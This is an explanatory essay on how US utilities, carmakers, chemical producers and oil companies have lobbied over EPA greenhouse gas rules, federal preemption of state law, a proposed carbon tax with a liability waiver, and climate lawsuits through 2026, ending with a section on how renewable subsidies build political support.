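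Growing demand for electricity, much of it from data centers, pushed utilities in the same direction. They wanted to build gas plants quickly and keep old coal plants open in case they were needed. When the second Trump administration proposed repealing the standards in 2025, EEI, the associations of rural cooperatives and public utilities, and coal companies filed comments supporting the repeal, according to Energy Central's *Utilities and fossil fuel industry support proposed Trump administration air pollution rollbacks*.

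But they did not all support the same repeal. The EPA preferred to find that power plants' greenhouse gases did not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution, which would have ended its regulation of those emissions. Its alternative was to repeal a narrower set of requirements, mainly those based on carbon capture. EEI preferred the alternative, which it called "grounded in established law", as Chemnick (2025) reported in *Industry shows tension over EPA plan to kill climate rule*.

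EEI had a legal reason for wanting the EPA to keep its authority. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a federal lawsuit against power companies over their emissions because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating those emissions. If the agency gives up that job, utilities could lose this defense. EEI warned the Court in 2022 that the resulting flood of lawsuits "would be chaos" (Plautz 2025, *EPA's climate rollback plan adds to power sector instability*). Coal producers have less reason to want the EPA to keep its authority, since any rule strict enough to matter would cut their sales.

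### Power plant rules in 2026

On September 14, 2026, the EPA repealed most of the 2024 standards and proposed to abolish all its remaining greenhouse gas rules for power plants. The final repeal removed the carbon capture standards for new gas plants and modified coal plants, and the guidelines for existing plants. EEI had backed a narrower option covering these same requirements, which the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Repeal of GHG Standards for EGUs* (2025) had listed a year earlier.

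All the main power industry groups welcomed the repeal. Lutz and Lawrence (2026) reported in *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* that EEI's chief legal officer supported removing the carbon capture standards. The head of America's Power, the renamed coal coalition, said the standards would have forced much of the coal fleet to retire early. But the sectors have different priorities for the standards that remain. Chemnick and Guillén (2026) reported in *EPA scraps climate curbs for U.S. power generation* that utilities and cooperatives objected to efficiency standards for new gas plants but largely ignored those for new coal plants, which nobody had built in the United States for 13 years.

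Rural electric cooperatives want the EPA to go further and repeal its emissions rules for gas power plants. Jim Matheson, chief executive of their association, urged the agency to "finish the job". He had explained why in August, when he called gas "the go-to for new generation in this country" (DiGangi, 2026, *Electric co-ops press for repeal of gas power plant emissions rules*).

The EPA (2026) estimates that the second step would save the industry much less than the first. The final repeal would save up to $310 billion, while abolishing the remaining rules would save $370 million in compliance costs over 20 years, or about a tenth of 1 percent as much. The agency has an interest in a high estimate for the repeal, but even if $310 billion is ten times too high, the second step saves comparatively little. A utility could easily decide that the savings don't justify the risk of new lawsuits.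 Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect fossil fuel companies from climate suits, and a law that also protected utilities would remove much of that risk.

Some utilities still plan for the possibility of new carbon rules. Chemnick (2026), in *Power companies are still planning for climate regulation. Sort of*, found that nearly all had dropped their plans to comply with the 2024 standards, and most no longer included climate regulation even in their alternative scenarios. But Duke's Kentucky subsidiary was considering a scenario in which the EPA issues a new rule in 2030. A gas plant approved in 2026 could operate for decades, through several changes of government, so its owner has more reason than a coal mine owner to want a mild rule that lasts. Hassanein (2026), in *States split over EPA proposal to drop GHG rules for power plants*, reported that the proposal to abolish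 the remaining standards had divided the states and drawn more than 165,000 comments, and was still pending in mid-November.

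## Why companies prefer one uniform rule to many local ones

Utilities welcomed the end of the carbon capture standards, but many still wanted the EPA to keep its power to regulate greenhouse gases. Other industries have asked Congress for national laws they once opposed, usually after states began to write their own. Companies call these differing state rules a patchwork, and they usually ask for preemption, which means that national law overrides state or local law. Frontier AI companies have also sought preemption of state AI laws.

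### What a company gains from uniformity

Companies most often cite compliance costs as the reason. A manufacturer facing five sets of state rules may need five designs, five rounds of testing and separate stocks of each product. If avoiding this duplication were its only concern, it would accept even the strictest state's rule for the whole country.

A company may also want its competitors to bear the same burden. DuPont wanted global limits on CFCs partly because the American aerosol ban had left its European competitors free to keep selling them. A company with this motive can also accept a strict rule, provided it applies to everyone.

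Other companies want a national rule because they expect it to be weaker. An industry that has lost in California may do better in Congress, where it has allies from states that depend on its jobs.

Federal regulation can also protect companies from lawsuits. A court can order a company to pay for past harm, in amounts the company can't predict, even if it broke no regulation. If a federal agency's authority blocks such suits, a company may want the agency to have that authority but hardly use it.

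Most companies probably have several of these motives at once. They have good reason to talk in public about the patchwork of local rules, since few people will sympathize with a request for weaker limits.

### Floors and ceilings

A national floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a ceiling is one they may not exceed. The Clean Air Act contains both. States may set stricter limits than the EPA's on power plants and factories. According to *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026), former EPA leaders from both parties' administrations told the Supreme Court in August 2026 that this applies to greenhouse gases. But the Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California.

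Suppose a manufacturer sells a million appliances a year. A national standard would add $10 to the cost of each one. A stricter state standard would add $15 to the cost of each appliance sold in that state, and each different state rule would cost another $3 million a year in design and testing.

| Invented example: yearly cost to the manufacturer | No national law | National floor | National ceiling |
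|---|---|---|---|
| No state acts | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| One state, with 10% of sales | $4.5 million | $13.5 million | $10 million |
| Five states, with 50% of sales and the same rule | $10.5 million | $15.5 million | $10 million |
| Five states, with 50% of sales and different rules | $22.5 million | $27.5 million | $10 million |

The manufacturer opposes any national law when only one state has acted. Once five states have adopted different rules, a national ceiling would save it $12.5 million a year, so it has reason to lobby for one. A floor would raise its costs, because it would have to meet both the national standard and the state rules, unless some states dropped theirs in response.

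The threat of state rules can therefore lead a company to support a federal law even if that law is weak. If Congress offered a ceiling that cost only $2 per appliance, the manufacturer would support it as soon as the first state acted. Without that ceiling, half its customters might have had the stricter standard.

### Carmakers and California

California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did, and in the mid-1960s other states prepared to follow. The legal scholars E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in 1985 that the threat of differing state standards turned carmakers from opponents of national standards into supporters. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards, but it let California continue with federal permission. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards but not write their own.

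Carmakers thus face at most two standards. But they argue that the standards apply to the average of all the cars a company sells, and that each state using California's rules could average only the cars sold there. A company could then meet the standard nationwide and still miss it in a state where customers mostly bought pickups.

In 2002 California passed the first state law to limit greenhouse gases from cars, and 13 other states later adopted its standards. Carmakers sued, and in 2007 they lost in federal courts in Vermont and California. In 2009 ten of them backed President Obama's plan for a national standard that would be about as strict as California's by 2016. California agreed to treat compliance with the federal standard as compliance with its own, and the companies dropped their lawsuits. The agreement suggests that they valued uniformity highly, although General Motors and Chrysler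 also depended on a federal rescue at the time and would have found it hard to refuse.

Carmakers' support weakened when a looser national standard became possible. Days after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, their trade association asked his transition team to reconsider the standards for 2022 to 2025. The new administration proposed freezing them and, in 2019, withdrew California's waiver. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California on standards looser than Obama's but stricter than Trump's, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the administration in court. General Motors changed sides within weeks of Joe Biden's election.

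In 2025 the auto industry's trade group lobbied Congress to block California's plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, and Congress blocked it. In March 2026 the Justice Department sued California over its carbon limits for cars, arguing that federal fuel economy standards preempt them. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath* (2026) points out that Congress had already abolished the penalties for missing those standards. If the government wins, carmakers will have a single national standard that carries no fines.

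### Chemical companies and HFCs

In 2017 a federal appeals court struck down much of an EPA rule against HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many uses. California put the lost restrictions into state law the following year, and Washington, Vermont, New Jersey and others followed. Chemours, formerly DuPont's refrigerant business, and Honeywell already sold newer refrigerants that warm the climate far less. They and makers of air conditioners asked Congress for a national law. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036.

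Senator John Barrasso, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill, wanted it to preempt state rules. The final compromise did so only for a few uses, such as medical inhalers and semiconductor manufacturing, and initially for only five years. States could set stricter rules for everything else, so the companies had accepted a law that mostly set a minimum standard.

The chemical producers' trade association had backed an 80 percent cut in 2014, before the states acted, so state rules can't be the main reason the producers supported the law. A national limit would also create a market for their new refrigerants, much as the Montreal Protocol had for HFCs. State rules probably had more influence on equipment makers, who faced different deadlines in different places, and on the timing of the law. The industry later supported the Kigali Amendment, which adds HFCs to the Montreal Protocol,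 and the Senate approved it in 2022.

### The finding that protected companies

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit any air pollutant from new vehicles that the agency judges to contribute to pollution endangering public health or welfare. In 2003 the EPA refused to apply this requirement to greenhouse gases, arguing that the Act did not cover global climate change. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007 and told the agency to make a scientific judgment about whether greenhouse gases met this test or give a reasonable explanation for not making one.

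The EPA responded in December 2009 with its endangerment finding, which determined that six greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. It set its first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in 2010, and later relied on the finding to limit carbon dioxide from power plants and methane from oil and gas facilities (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026).

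The EPA's authority also gave utilities a legal defense against lawsuits over their emissions, which they later feared losing. In 2004, eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five large power companies in federal court to force them to cut emissions. They argued that the emissions were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares. Their claim relied on federal common law, the rules that federal judges develop where Congress has not legislated. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against them 8 to 0 because the EPA's authority left "no room for a parallel track" in the courts.

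The Court added that this would hold even if the EPA decided to set no limits. Companies could therefore have both lenient regulation and legal protection, as long as the EPA had the power to regulate. The Court left open whether people could sue under state law instead, and dozens of cities, counties and states have since sued oil companies that way.

### Why industry warned against repeal

By February 2025 the EPA's new administrator, Lee Zeldin, had urged the White House to challenge the finding. *Energy industry to EPA* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that oil companies and utilities were worried. Jeff Holmstead, an energy industry lawyer, said industry groups had been asking the administration to leave the finding alone. He predicted that overturning it would lead to "a lot more nuisance lawsuits" and deprive oil companies of one of their best arguments for getting them dismissed.

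When EEI, the utilities' association, backed the narrower power plant repeal that August, it asked for a modest rule that would "survive legal scrutiny" and give companies certainty about their investments, Chemnick reported. In 2023, EEI had already said it wanted "legally durable" power plant standards while seeking changes to the Biden administration's proposal (Edison Electric Institute, *EEI Files Comments on EPA's Proposed Rules to Regulate Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, 2023).

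Kranz and colleagues note that industry largely did not call for repeal of the endangerment finding when the EPA asked for comments, and that many commenters feared lawsuits and state action. But the oil industry was divided. Four regional oil associations, including the Permian Basin Petroleum Association, supported repeal in the Mountain States Legal Foundation's *Comments on Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards* (2025). Climate lawsuits have mostly targeted very large companies, so small producers had less need for the legal protection that federal regulation offered.

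API tried to keep the part of the finding that helped its members. In January 2026 its president, Mike Sommers, said API supported repealing it for vehicles but not for power plants and other stationary sources (Volcovici, 2026, *US oil lobby group backs repeal of key climate rule for vehicles*). He said the EPA clearly had authority over stationary sources and that API supported federal regulation of methane. The distinction also suited oil companies because vehicle standards reduce demand for gasoline, while the EPA's authority over industrial emissions supports the companies' defense in court.

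### The repeal and the lawsuits

On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded the finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It argued that the Act covers only pollution that does harm locally or regionally, that new American vehicles emit too little to matter by themselves, and that regulating them would be futile. It also said Congress had not clearly given it such a large power. The agency dropped an attack on climate science from its draft.

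That omission may matter to companies. In *EPA endangerment repeal could expose industry to legal blowback* (Chemnick and Clark, 2026), environmental lawyer Seth Jaffe says that a repeal based partly on science might have let the Supreme Court side with the EPA and still leave the preemption of state law in place. The agency would then have had the power to regulate but found no need to use it. Instead, the EPA said it had no power over these emissions, which undercuts the reasoning that protected the power companies in 2011.

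The EPA insists that states still cannot set emission standards for new cars, "full stop", even if it has set none itself. For greenhouse gases, that would leave no federal limit and bar states from setting their own. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, thinks states would have the better argument if they challenged this. Donald Kochan of George Mason University disagrees that the repeal weakens companies' defenses, because courts would look at what Congress intended, not what an agency later chose to do. Kochan's argument is a good one as long as the courts have not accepted the EPA's reading of the law. If they accept it, they will have decided that Congress never gave the EPA the power to set these limits, and the 2011 ruling will be much harder to rely on.

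On February 18, seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the EPA's repeal of the 2009 endangerment finding, and a coalition including more than 20 states followed in March, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The repeal took effect on April 20. In July, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo its futility analysis, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on November 19, as were challenges to the September repeal of the power plant standards.

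Oil companies are asking the Supreme Court to stop climate suits brought under state law. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, accuse ExxonMobil and Suncor of deceptive marketing and want them to pay for climate damage. At the hearing on October 5, the companies' lawyer made a version of the patchwork argument, warning that "some 90,000 municipalities" could make energy policy through juries. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reported that the justices seemed divided. Samuel Alito had withdrawn, so a 4–4 tie was possible, which would let the case continue in Colorado.

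The Justice Department supported the companies, telling the Court that state suits would "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator". Chemnick suggested in August that the administration might be delaying its power plant repeal to avoid contradicting this argument. But the EPA issued the repeal three weeks before the hearing and proposed declaring that it had no authority over power plants' greenhouse gases either.

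Companies that want both light regulation and legal protection may do best if the EPA loses the endangerment case and then regulates as little as the law allows. A broad victory over Boulder would also help them, as would an act of Congress barring climate lawsuits.

### Testing support for a national rule

A company's call for one national standard reveals little until the company says how strict the standard should be. It also matters whether the company still supports the standard once the threat of local rules has gone.

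The HFC producers backed a deep cut of 85 percent, and their support began before the state rules and lasted after Congress had acted. Carmakers accepted a strict standard in 2009, but their trade association sought a weaker one as soon as Washington seemed willing to grant it. Cheap gasoline may explain part of that change, since it had shifted customers toward larger vehicles. The split among carmakers in 2019 is better evidence of what they wanted, because companies in the same market chose differently when the federal government offered to remove California's standards.

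EEI and API have not yet faced the second part of the test, because the lawsuits continue. EEI asked for a modest rule, and API wanted no greenhouse gas limits on vehicles at all. If the Supreme Court or Congress ends the climate suits, both associations will lose a major reason to defend the EPA's authority. If they keep defending it, they probably value stable regulation for its own sake, or at least fear what states would do if the EPA lost that authority.

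## What oil companies asked for in return for supporting a carbon tax

In February 2017 a group of senior Republicans proposed protecting oil companies from climate lawsuits in exchange for their accepting a national carbon tax. The proposal is usually named after two members of the group, former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz. ExxonMobil, which had campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol 20 years earlier, was among its first corporate supporters.

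### The Baker-Shultz plan

The group published its plan, *The Conservative Case for Carbon Dividends*, through a new organization, the Climate Leadership Council. The tax would start at $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, or about 36 cents per gallon of gasoline. It would raise about $194 billion a year at first, according to Scientific American's *Republicans Offer to Tax Carbon Emissions*. The government would return all of this money to the public in equal shares, which the Council called carbon dividends. The Council estimated that a family of four would receive $2,000 a year.

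The plan also included a border adjustment, a charge on imports from countries without a similar carbon price. If a foreign mill released two tons of carbon dioxide to make a ton of steel, the importer would pay $80. American exporters would get their tax back, so it would not put them at a disadvantage abroad.

In exchange, the government would phase out much of the EPA's authority over carbon dioxide and repeal President Obama's Clean Power Plan. A strong carbon tax would also, according to the paper, make possible "an end to federal and state tort liability for emitters". A tort is a wrong for which the injured party can sue, so this was a proposal for a liability waiver, a law protecting companies from lawsuits over harm their products have caused.

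The Climate Leadership Council's *Founding Statement* (2017), a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal that June, mentioned only "the rollback of carbon regulations that are no longer necessary", and not the liability waiver. Within weeks, three California communities sued dozens of fossil fuel companies over rising seas, and many other local governments followed. The lawsuits made the waiver much more valuable to the companies but harder to defend in public, and the Council dropped it in 2019.

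In 2020 the Council published a revised plan. The tax would still start at $40, in 2017 dollars, but would rise 5 percent a year above inflation, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *The Climate Leadership Council's Carbon Dividends Plan*. At that rate it would reach about $65 after ten years and $106 after twenty, and would rise faster if the country missed its emission targets. The tax would still replace federal carbon rules for power plants and factories.

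BP, ExxonMobil, Shell and Total joined the Climate Leadership Council in 2017, and ConocoPhillips joined later. Chevron did not join. Some companies committed more firmly than others. In the Council's *Bipartisan Climate Roadmap* (2020), ConocoPhillips supported "the development of" a plan based on the four pillars, while Calpine, which runs gas-fired power plants, wrote that it was "proud to endorse" the plan itself.

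Gas producers and gas-fired power companies had good reason to like the starting rate. In the hypothetical electricity market described earlier, gas was the cheapest source of power when the carbon price was between $16 and $57 per tonne. A tax that starts at $40 and rises 5 percent a year stays below $57 for about seven years. ExxonMobil was then one of the largest gas producers in the United States.

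### The case for the trade

Supporters argued that a tax cuts emissions more cheaply than separate rules. Suppose a power company can cut up to 2 million tons for $15 a ton, and a cement maker can cut 1 million tons for $80 a ton. A rule that makes each of them cut 1 million tons costs $95 million. Under a $40 tax, the power company cuts 2 million tons for $30 million, because each cut is cheaper than paying the tax, and the cement maker pays the tax instead. Emissions fall by the same amount for less than a third of the cost. The tax payments go back to households, so they are a cost to the companies but not to the country.

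A regulator could in theory get the same result by ordering only the power company to make cuts, but it would have to know every company's costs. With a tax, each company uses what it knows about its own costs.

Companies also wanted predictable policy. The Clean Power Plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the next administration repealed it. A company planning a refinery or power plant that will run for 40 years can account for a scheduled tax much more easily than for rules that change with each president.

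The Council also thought the dividend would protect the tax from repeal. It claimed that 70 percent of Americans would gain financially, since wealthier people buy more energy and goods but would get the same payment as everyone else. Citizens' Climate Lobby, which campaigns for a similar tax and takes no money from the oil and gas industry, reported that a poll for the Council found four-to-one support for the plan, including 75 percent support among Republicans under 40. A Republican strategist's firm ran the poll. Support for a tax often falls once opponents start advertising against it.

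On this view, the oil companies were simply bargaining, as utilities had when they asked for free permits in 2009 and DuPont had when it wanted CFC limits to apply to its foreign competitors. The Council claimed its tax would cut emissions more than all existing and earlier climate regulations combined. If so, environmentalists would be exchanging weaker policies for a stronger one.

### The case against it

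Critics doubted that the tax could cut emissions as much as all the rules it replaced. A $40 tax can close many coal plants, but it adds only 36 cents to a gallon of gasoline, which does little to change what people drive. In 2023 the EPA estimated the damage from carbon at about $190 per ton. By that estimate, the cement maker's $80 cut is worth making, but a $40 tax is too low to bring it about. A higher tax would solve this problem, but the companies had not offered to support one.

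A later government could also repeal the tax more easily than it could restore the lawsuits. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later. If Congress ended the lawsuits in exchange for a tax and a later Congress repealed the tax, the cities would not automatically get their cases back. By then some evidence and witnesses would be gone, and legal deadlines for new suits might have passed.

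The waiver could also make a carbon tax worthwhile for an oil company even if the tax were much larger than the legal bill it avoided. Companies can pass much of a carbon tax on to customers because it raises their competitors' costs too. A court judgment for past conduct is harder to pass on because it doesn't change the cost of producing the next barrel, so shareholders would bear most of it.

Critics also argued that a company risks little by endorsing a tax that is unlikely to pass. The expected cost of an endorsement is:

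Expected cost = increase in the chance of passage × loss to the company if the tax passes

If a tax would cost a company $5 billion, an endorsement that raises the chance of passage from 1 percent to 1.2 percent has an expected cost of $10 million, which the company may easily recover in goodwill. An endorsement that raises the chance from 45 to 50 percent has an expected cost of $250 million. An endorsement is therefore better evidence of what a company wants if it comes when the vote is close.

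Congress was not close to voting on a carbon tax in these years. In July 2018 the House voted 229 to 180 for a resolution stating that a carbon tax would harm the economy.

The concessions could change this calculation. If they were worth $6 billion to the company, it would gain $1 billion from the package and would have a reason to work for it. But it would gain $6 billion if it got the concessions without the tax.

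### What the companies did

ExxonMobil first endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009 and then opposed the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill. A company could honestly prefer a tax, since permit prices can swing widely, but Congress was already preparing to consider cap and trade when ExxonMobil endorsed the tax.

After joining the Council, ExxonMobil pledged $1 million over two years to Americans for Carbon Dividends, a group formed in 2018 to lobby for the plan. ConocoPhillips pledged $2 million. ExxonMobil's pledge came to $500,000 a year, less than 5 percent of the about $11 million it reported spending on all federal lobbying in 2018. Lobbying reports don't show whether a company's support was sincere, because companies don't have to disclose which side they took.

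#### Washington State's carbon fee

In November 2018 Washington State voted on Initiative 1631, a proposed fee of $15 per metric ton of carbon dioxide that would have risen by $2 a year plus inflation. The oil industry's campaign against the measure raised more than $31 million, about twice what supporters raised. BP, which owned the state's largest refinery, gave about $13 million. The measure lost with 43 percent of the vote.

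BP supported a $40 national tax while paying to defeat a $15 state fee. It said the state initiative was badly designed because it exempted several large emitters, including a coal plant, and left other state and local carbon rules in place. The state would also have spent the money on clean energy and other projects, whereas the Council's plan would have returned it to the public.

BP's later conduct partly supports this explanation. In 2021 it backed a Washington law that capped emissions and made companies buy permits. The law gave refineries free permits and barred other state programs from regulating the same factories and power plants. BP seems to have been willing to accept a carbon price with terms like these and to spend heavily against one without them. Its spending against Initiative 1631 is better evidence of its position than the endorsement is, because the initiative had a real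 chance of passing.

#### The McCoy recording

In May 2021 reporters from Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, posed as recruiters and interviewed Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington, on a video call. Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast the recording on June 30. McCoy said a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one "gives us a talking point" when people asked what the company supported. He also said ExxonMobil had fought some climate science and worked through "shadow groups".

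ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, replied that the comments "in no way represent the company's position" and that the company was firmly committed to carbon pricing. He said McCoy had never helped develop its policy positions. McCoy apologized, and the Council suspended ExxonMobil's membership that August.

The recording is good evidence of how one lobbyist used the endorsement, but weaker evidence of why executives made it. McCoy thought he was talking to a possible employer and may have wanted to sound shrewd. His prediction was also reasonable, and a company can want a policy it doesn't expect to get. Still, explaining ExxonMobil's position to Congress was part of his job, and he gave no sign that he was trying to get the tax passed. His account also fits the company's small pledge to the lobbying campaign.

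#### API's endorsement

In March 2021, two months after President Biden took office, API endorsed making carbon pricing the government's main climate policy. It wanted a carbon price instead of new mandates, but it did not say how high the price should be or back a bill. Later that year Congress began considering a fee on methane leaking from oil and gas operations, and API opposed it.

The fee became law in 2022, at $900 per metric ton of methane for 2024, rising to $1,500 for 2026. A ton of methane warms the climate about 28 times as much as a ton of carbon dioxide over a century, so the fee was equivalent to a carbon price of about $32 per ton, rising to $54. In 2025 Congress postponed the fee until 2034.

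API could partly defend its opposition to the methane fee, because its 2021 position treated methane separately and supported regulating it directly. It also objected that companies would have to pay the fee on top of complying with EPA methane rules, although the law exempted facilities that met certain conditions under those rules. But the fee was the closest thing to a carbon price that Congress passed in these years, and it fell directly on API's members, who could not pass it on to drivers as easily as a gasoline tax.

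### The shield without the tax

By 2025 the industry's allies were seeking protection from lawsuits separately from a carbon tax. *Trump and Republicans Join Big Oil's All-Out Push* (Drugmand 2025) describes efforts by Republican attorneys general, members of Congress, industry groups and the president to stop cities and states from holding fossil fuel companies liable for climate damage. Sixteen attorneys general proposed a shield modeled on a 2005 law that protects gun manufacturers. In January 2026 API made ending state climate lawsuits one of its main priorities for the year, according to *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday*, a press release from the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports the lawsuits.

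On April 16, 2026, Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act (H.R. 8330 and S. 4340). The heads of API and the refiners' trade association spoke in favor of it, according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *GOP lawmakers propose Stop Climate Shakedowns Act in Congress* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Climate Shakedowns Act of 2026* would bar anyone from suing an oil, gas or coal company over harm from climate change, in state or federal court. Judges would have to dismiss pending cases immediately. The ban would also cover claims that a company misled the public or failed to warn it. The bill contains no carbon tax and no limit on emissions.

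The bill would also void state laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage. Vermont and New York have passed such laws, and New York's would collect $75 billion over 25 years, according to an article posted by Representative Hageman's office. That averages $3 billion a year, a small fraction of what the Council's tax would have raised, but companies would find it hard to pass on to customers because it is a charge for past emissions.

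The bill's supporters call the lawsuits an attempt by a few states to set national policy. In *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill To Shield American Energy Producers* (2026), Hageman's office described them as "leftist legal crusades punishing lawful activity". Supporters have a serious argument that one state's courts should not decide what the whole country pays for energy. But the bill would make greenhouse gases exclusively a federal matter just as the EPA was denying that it had the authority to regulate many of them. Together, these positions would leave states powerless to act while few federal rules were in place.

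Power companies might get less protection than oil companies. The bill defines energy as oil, gas, coal and products made from them, but not electricity. A utility that only burns fuel to generate power would have to rely on a separate clause, which bars private state-law claims over harm from greenhouse gases. It is unclear whether that clause would stop a suit by a state government.

The House Judiciary Committee scheduled a meeting for September 16, 2026, to consider amendments to the bill and decide whether to send it to the full House. By then Hageman had 20 Republican co-sponsors. Ten governors, 21 state attorneys general and local officials, the National Association of Counties, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had publicly opposed the bill. Republicans hold 53 Senate seats, so they would need at least seven other votes to overcome a filibuster. If the bill does not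 become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Some companies may have sincerely supported a carbon tax, even though the bill would shield them from climate lawsuits without one. BP and Shell are separate from the refiners' association, and a company can support a tax and also think that climate lawsuits are unfair. But the industry had less reason to offer a tax by 2026, because the EPA had repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and most of those for power plants. Companies had therefore already received much of what the Council had proposed in exchange for a tax. A company that still wanted the bargain could ask Congress to add a carbon tax to the bill, but the bill's text gives no sign that any company succeeded.

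### What the Supreme Court could decide

Oil companies may get much of the same protection from the Supreme Court in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, the Colorado case argued on October 5, 2026. Boulder sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, and the companies contend that state courts cannot decide who pays for damage from a global problem.

Key Supreme Court justices seemed wary of how far local governments' climate lawsuits could spread but torn over how federal and state law fit together (Associated Press, *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits*, 2026). The Court should decide the Boulder case before the summer of 2027 (CU Boulder Today, *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?*, 2026). Its decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar cases go ahead (Kusnetz, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against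 Oil Companies*, 2026).

The bill and the case overlap, but they would not settle the same things.

| | Congress passes the bill | The Court rules for the companies | The Court rules for Boulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits like Boulder's | Judges must dismiss them | Most would probably end | They can continue toward trial |
| Suits over misleading marketing | Dismissed if they seek relief for climate harm | Depends on the Court's reasoning | They can continue |
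| State laws charging companies for climate damage | Void | Probably easier to challenge | Probably easier to defend |
| New federal tax or limit on carbon | None | None | None |

Even if the Court rules for Boulder, the companies would owe nothing unless the city and county proved that the companies had deceived people and that this caused particular costs in Colorado. Proving this could take years. The Court could also leave the main question open by deciding that it took the case too early, because Colorado's courts have not finished with it.

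If the companies win broadly, a future Congress that wants a carbon tax will have less to offer them in return for their support. If Boulder wins and the bill fails, the companies' possible losses will grow with each case that reaches trial, and they may again be willing to accept a tax in return for a waiver.

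## How climate policy creates industries that defend it

Oil companies wanted concessions in return for supporting a carbon tax. A government that doesn't want to make them can instead build up companies that profit from climate policy, and hope they become strong enough to defend it.

Climate policy can create industries that defend it, a process political scientists call policy feedback. A government subsidizes renewable power or requires utilities to buy some. Companies respond by building wind farms and factories, hiring workers and attracting investors. They then form trade associations and lobby to keep the policy they depend on. If they grow large enough, they may also support measures that hurt their competitors, such as a carbon price.

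The first step can quickly create a strong interest. The main American wind subsidy pays about 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour for a project's first ten years, according to Balkir's *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026). At that rate, a 200-megawatt wind farm running at 40 percent of capacity would collect about $19 million a year.

### Carrots before sticks

*Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) argues that subsidies should come before penalties. A carbon price imposes large costs on a few organized companies and spreads its benefits across the public, so the companies fight it harder than the public defends it. A subsidy concentrates benefits on a few companies and spreads the costs, and the companies it supports can later become allies in imposing penalties on polluters.

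The main evidence was the order in which governments adopted policies. By 2013, 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions had some form of carbon pricing. *Incentives to use more clean energy work best* (Hulac, 2015) reported that about two-thirds of them had first adopted a renewable mandate or a feed-in tariff, which guarantees renewable producers a price. Nina Kelsey, one of the researchers, noted that cap-and-trade plans had failed in Australia and the US Congress, where strong renewable policies were not already in place.

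*Renewable Energy for Climate Policy?* (Møller 2025) objects that subsidies are easier to pass than carbon prices, so they would usually come first even if they had no effect on later policy. The sample also includes only governments that adopted carbon pricing. If two-thirds of the governments without a carbon price had renewable policies too, those policies would not have made a carbon price any more likely.

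Møller tested the theory more directly, using data from many countries over up to 30 years. Countries with larger renewable industries were not systematically more likely to price carbon or remove fossil fuel subsidies, once other differences were taken into account. In the European Union, low-carbon companies lobbied mostly about support for their own industries. When they lobbied on broader climate policy, high-carbon companies vastly outnumbered them.

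Earlier research does show that renewable industries help win more support for renewables. Policies that help renewables therefore seem to build support for more such policies, but not reliably for policies that restrict or penalize emissions. Balkir found a similar pattern among American voters by studying a rule that gave larger tax credits to fossil-fuel-dependent areas whose unemployment rate was at least the national average. In the areas that qualified, support for state renewable mandates rose by 5 percentage points relative to fossil-fuel-dependent areas that did not, and by 10.5 points among moderate Republicans. Support for limits on carbon emissions did not rise comparably.

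### Germany's feed-in tariffs

Germany's renewable industry was strong enough to save its subsidies in the 1990s but not to keep them as generous later. A 1991 law made utilities buy renewable power at prices tied to what customers paid for electricity. When the government tried to cut the prices utilities paid in 1997, metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined wind and solar companies in protest. The plan lost by one vote in a parliamentary committee, according to a 2006 history by Staffan Jacobsson and Volkmar Lauber.

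In 2000 a new German government passed a stronger law, which guaranteed prices for 20 years. Solar power earned about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price of electricity. Renewables grew from about 6 percent of Germany's electricity that year to about a quarter in 2013.

Customers paid for this growth through a surcharge, which rose from about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 5.3 cents in 2013. For a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the annual cost rose from about €70 to €185. Solar panel prices had fallen faster than the government reduced the tariffs, so new owners made large profits and people rushed to install panels.

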